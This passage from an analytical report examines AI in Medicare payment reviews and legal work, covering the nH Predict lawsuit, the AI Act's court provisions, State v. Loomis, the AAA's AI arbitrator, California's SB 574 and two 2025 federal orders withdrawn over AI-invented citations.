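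Only a licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare not pay. Critics point out that the reviewing companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. If that share were 10%, stopping a $15,000 procedure would earn a company $1,500, while approving it would earn nothing. CMS says it adjusts payments for the quality of the reviews and checks the companies' decisions. These safeguards are useful, and requiring a license helps ensure that reviewers are competent, but the reviewers still work for a company that profits from refusals. A flat fee per review would remove that incentive, though it would give the companies less reason to look for waste.

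### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit about AI and payment for care, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns refusals to pay during treatment. The estates of two former patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital.

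Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family then paid more than $12,000 a month for about a year until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who did not follow its predictions. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

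In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions, so the plaintiffs can try to prove that it broke this promise. The ruling did not establish that nH Predict made any decision or was often wrong.

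*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, found that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company made several changes to its review process in that period, so the increase doesn't show what nH Predict contributed. Better evidence would be how often payment ended on the predicted day, compared with the dates reviewers chose for similar patients without seeing a prediction.

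Medicare patients must normally complete several stages of appeal before they can sue. Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from this requirement, partly because further delay could cause harm. A patient in a nursing home may get only two days' notice that her coverage is ending. She can ask an outside organisation for a fast review, but the plaintiffs allege that patients who won such appeals soon received new refusals. Each new refusal would force her to choose again between paying for her care and leaving before the appeal was over.

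## Limits in courts and legal practice

Courts have better procedures for correcting mistakes than most employers or insurers do. The losing side usually gets written reasons, has a fixed period to appeal, and can put its case to judges who took no part in the first decision. But an appeal only covers what a court decided. Lawyers also use AI to advise clients and draft filings, and errors in that work are found in other ways or are never found.

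| Work | How someone can correct an error | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a case | Appeal, or a request to reopen the case | Time in custody; a home or business lost in the meantime |
| Advising a client | New advice, or a negligence claim against the lawyer | A missed deadline; a settlement the client has already signed |
| Drafting a filing | Withdraw or amend it | The other side's costs; a ruling that relied on the error |

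Mistakes in court filings are the easiest to correct because an opponent has a reason to look for them, but nobody has the same reason to check advice given to a client. If software misstates a deadline and the client misses it, she can sue her lawyer, but she generally has to prove that she would have won the original case.

Appeals also have limits. An American appeal court normally accepts the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, so an appeal may fail even if the judge overlooked a witness's testimony because an AI summary omitted it. In federal civil cases, a party who wants to reopen a judgment because of a mistake or new evidence has at most a year to ask.

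Pretrial detention is the clearest case of a harm that no later ruling can reverse. Suppose a judge jails a defendant because a tool overstated her risk, and an appeal court frees her after 40 days. A court that later convicts her will normally deduct the 40 days from her sentence, but if it acquits her, there is no sentence to reduce. Detention can also affect the verdict. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared defendants who happened to get stricter or more lenient bail judges. They found that detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and winning an appeal against the detention doesn't undo a guilty plea.

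### The AI Act's rules for courts

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Recital 61 includes systems used for the same purposes in arbitration and similar procedures whose results have legal effects for the parties. The recital allows AI to support judges but not replace them, because the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

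A recital imposes no duty of its own. The binding duties are those for all high-risk systems, which, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, apply to courts from 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't specify how much of a generated judgment a judge must rewrite, or even read, for the decision to count as human-driven.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of which systems count as high-risk.

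| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Drafting judgments, including in small claims | Improving the style of a judgment that a judge has written |
| Choosing precedents to fit the facts of a case | Searching a database by keyword |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | Sorting claims by type, such as contract or inheritance |
| Summarising the key arguments in a transcript | Transcribing the hearing |
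| Proposing text for repetitive cases based on earlier outcomes | Building a timeline from the evidence |

Small claims are not exempt, because a draft decision is so close to the final one. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that summarised the Commission's draft guidelines. The Act thus avoids the loophole described earlier in Article 22 of the GDPR.

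The right-hand column is less convincing. The Commission accepts that transcription errors may affect fundamental rights, but it doesn't classify transcription software as high-risk because the software isn't meant to analyse anything. If the software turns "I did not sign" into "I did sign", the judge will analyse the wrong evidence. A timeline that omits an important email has much the same effect as a ranking that leaves a strong applicant's file unread. Regulating every office tool in a courthouse as high-risk would be excessive, but courts should at least keep the recordings so that someone can check a disputed sentence.

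### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

American courts considered how much a judge may rely on software well before language models could draft judgments. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that compares an offender with groups of other people and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

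The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) recounts that the sentencing judge cited these scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. Loomis's two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the tool improperly considered his gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the entry listing 12 prior arrests. Checking the answers lets a defendant catch wrong data, but not a flaw in the formula. A year later, the court in the Houston teachers' case was less willing to accept secret scores. One difference is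 that the sentencing judge in *Loomis* had given other reasons for the sentence.

Those other reasons largely decided the case. At a later hearing, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the scores. But the judge explained this only after Loomis had objected, and at sentencing he had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. Nobody can test such a claim in a single case, but a court could test it across many by withholding the scores at random, as the researchers did in the Wisconsin bail trial.

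The ruling allows judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may use it to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it isn't the deciding factor. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

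Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
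- Northpointe developed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score of eight but don't show how far to discount it. It would help more to know how many people with that score in Wisconsin went on to reoffend. According to the ruling, the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, which is a useful benchmark. If judges sentenced 300 people with high scores and treated only three of them (1%) as lower risks, the warnings would probably not be working.

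### An AI system that drafts arbitral awards

In *Loomis*, the software supplied one factor and a judge wrote the decision. The American Arbitration Association has given AI a larger role. On 3 November 2025, it made what it calls an AI arbitrator available for construction disputes that involve two parties and no oral hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

Both parties must agree to use the association's arbitration software, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. They submit their documents, and the software reviews them, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, according to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026). A named human arbitrator can amend the draft before signing it, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The association trained the software on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

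AAA-ICDR calls the parties the first level of human oversight. They know the dispute better than anyone, so they are well placed to notice if the software has misinterpreted a claim, but they are less able to notice if it tends to undervalue a certain type of evidence, because they see only their own case.

The association planned to extend the tool in 2026 to insurance disputes and to payment disputes between insurers and healthcare providers, according to the law firm Aceris Law. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the association was still using the tool only for construction disputes.

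### Do consent and a narrow scope justify more automation?

There is a good case for automating some of this work because the parties are usually businesses, the dispute is about money, and participation is voluntary. Alvarez & Marsal report projected savings of 30–50% in cost and 20–35% in time. Without automation, a small subcontractor may give up a valid claim because pursuing it would cost too much, and counts of wrong awards don't include that loss.

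Whether the saving is worth the risk depends on the amount in dispute. Suppose arbitration would cost a subcontractor $10,000 and the AI arbitrator saves 40% of that. She has a valid claim for $50,000:

$4,000 ÷ $50,000 = 8%

The saving offsets an increase of up to eight percentage points in her chance of wrongly losing. For a $1 million claim, a saving five times as large would offset only two points. So a limit on the amount claimed matters at least as much as a limit on the type of dispute.

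Consent is also weaker if a party gives it before a dispute begins. A subcontractor who accepts a standard contract with an AI arbitration clause may have no real choice and can't know what any dispute will be about. If both sides choose the AI arbitrator after the dispute has begun, they can judge whether the documents contain everything relevant, but one side may refuse because it prefers delay.

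The difficulty of appealing is the strongest reason for caution. Money lost through a wrong award could in principle be returned, but, as noted earlier, a factual mistake is generally not grounds for overturning the award. The error is therefore permanent only because of the procedure, which the parties can change. Under the American Arbitration Association's optional rules, they can agree in advance to allow an appeal to other arbitrators, including over clearly wrong findings of fact. Combining such an appeal with the AI arbitrator would reduce the saving but make errors much easier to undo.

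Without an appeal, the arbitrator who signs the award is the last real check. Consent and a narrow scope justify letting software write the draft, but not reviewing it less carefully. The arbitrator should read the main documents and note a provisional view before opening the draft. The association could also publish how often arbitrators change the result, since parties need to know how often this safeguard works to give informed consent to it.

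The planned extensions would need separate justification. Disputes between insurers and hospitals are fairly similar to construction disputes, because both sides are organisations arguing over money. An individual policyholder whose house has burned down has less bargaining power and may not be able to wait.

California seems to have ruled out the AI arbitrator even for businesses that agree to use it. Its new law, SB 574, forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (text in GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that California-based arbitrations could not use the association's tool. The final text keeps the prohibition and makes no exception for parties who agree. The association could argue that the human arbitrator still makes every decision, but that argument is difficult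 to make if the software has already determined who wins. The section on arbitrators sets no penalty, so courts may have to decide whether a violation justifies setting aside an award.

### What lawyers must check

Lawyers had a duty to verify their work long before they used AI. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) explains that judges can impose sanctions for violations and refer lawyers to state disciplinary authorities. The office doesn't count AI-related cases nationally.

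Language models can produce plausible citations to cases that don't exist, or attribute invented quotations to real cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented. According to Shu Firm's *California’s SB 574*, the court emphasised that lawyers must personally read and verify what they cite. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) cites a researcher's list of 1,641 legal decisions involving material invented by AI. The list leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and it doesn't give an error rate because there is no count of all AI-assisted filings.

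California's SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, makes some of these professional duties law. A lawyer may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Lawyers who use it for assistance must keep confidential information out of systems that others can access, take reasonable steps to verify the output, correct errors, and disclose the use of AI for every document they submit to a court. The text gives no starting date, so under the state's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027.

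Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* describes the law as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. The statute doesn't contain those words or define "delegate", a gap that Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) criticises. Since the law regulates lawyers who use AI "to assist", it can't ban every AI-drafted paragraph. On a reasonable reading, a lawyer may start from an AI draft if she checks it and decides for herself which arguments to make, but she has delegated the work if she forwards AI advice to a client without reading it.

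Under SB 574, a lawyer responsible for submitting a court filing must personally verify every citation in it. The July version required the lawyer to have "read and verified" the citation, but the final text requires only verification, so a lawyer could now argue that confirming a case exists is enough, even if she never read it. A late amendment also changed "the attorney" to "an attorney", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), so one member of a team can apparently do the checking.

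The law is therefore most precise about filings, where an opponent is likely to check the citations anyway. It requires only "reasonable steps" for advice, which only the client may ever see. This is partly because courts can examine filings, whereas advice is usually confidential.

Lawyers can also generally avoid sanctions under the rule on filings if they withdraw or correct a false citation within 21 days of a formal challenge. This encourages quick corrections, which are more useful to the court than a fine. But by then the opponent has spent time finding the error, and a careless lawyer loses little by waiting to see whether anyone notices.

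Judges have lighter duties than lawyers. The July version of the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they had relied on generative AI for a ruling. The final law only requires California's Judicial Council to revisit its existing guidance, which asks judges to consider disclosing AI use in content they provide to the public. A lawyer may therefore have to disclose her own use of AI without learning whether the judge used it too. Los Angeles is already testing an AI clerk for judges, according to the Assembly committee.

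### Two court orders withdrawn in 2025

Two federal judges withdrew faulty orders in July 2025. One of them, Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A letter from Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) lists the errors that the company's lawyers found in his order, including invented quotations and misstated outcomes of earlier cases. Neals (2025) replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy, and that an early draft had gone onto the court's public record by mistake.

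In Mississippi, federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, his order misquoted the law, named parties who weren't in the case and referred to four people who didn't appear in it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. He said the order was an early draft and blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

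| | New Jersey | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Order issued | 30 June | 20 July |
| Who raised the errors | CorMedix's lawyers, on 22 July | The state's lawyers, after consulting the other side, on 22 July |
| Correction | Withdrawn; new opinion in late August | Replaced on 23 July |

Neals wrote that the withdrawal had avoided any irreparable harm. That seems plausible, because Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his new opinion reached the same result. But if a faulty order had detained someone for the same three weeks, a new opinion could not have undone the harm. Both corrections depended on capable lawyers who checked the judge's work. A person without a lawyer might have assumed that the quotations were real.

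Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would rely on them, and Grassley asked the judges to restore them. A copy clearly marked "withdrawn" would have warned readers just as well and let them see what had gone wrong. Wingate's order is still available only because a party attached it to a later motion.

### Why signatures did not prevent these errors

Each judge signed his faulty ruling, according to The Washington Times (2025). Neither explained in his letter how he came to sign an unreviewed draft. As with the batches of refusals at Cigna, a signature shows who is responsible for a decision but not whether that person reviewed it.

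Having several reviewers doesn't solve this if one mistake can bypass them all. If three people each independently catch 80% of invented citations, only 0.8% get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if someone files a draft before any of them has seen it, all the invented citations get through. Both judges described this kind of failure. A court could prevent it by setting up its filing system to block staff from publishing an opinion until each reviewer has recorded a check.

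The errors are also hard to spot without opening the source, because an invented quotation can have a plausible case name, court and year. Checking the 23 quotations in *Noland* at five minutes each would have taken just under two hours, or about $770 of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. A lawyer who considered only the $10,000 fine would save money on average by skipping the check if the chance of getting caught were below about 8%. Damage to her reputation and the risk of discipline make skipping it a bad gamble, but these penalties deter only lawyers who know that the software invents things, and the lawyer in *Noland* said he hadn't known.

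None of this proves that signatures are useless. The 1,641 decisions include only the failures, and nobody counts the lawyers who checked their citations because they had to sign. Without a signature, a law firm could also more easily blame an intern or the software.

Requiring staff to do a specific check is a better safeguard than a general promise. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and has staff print all the cited cases and attach them to the final draft. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so this step exposes invented cases even if the person doing it is tired or trusts the software. It wouldn't have caught the wrong parties in his order, because finding that error required comparing the order with the case file. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing, but his intern had already broken the unwritten version, so the stricter review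 he also introduced will probably matter more.

Courts could use a program without generative AI to check every filing and draft order for whether each cited case exists and whether quotations from it are accurate. Lawyers and judges would then have more time for the harder task of checking whether the cases support the argument, because the software would already have removed the invented citations.
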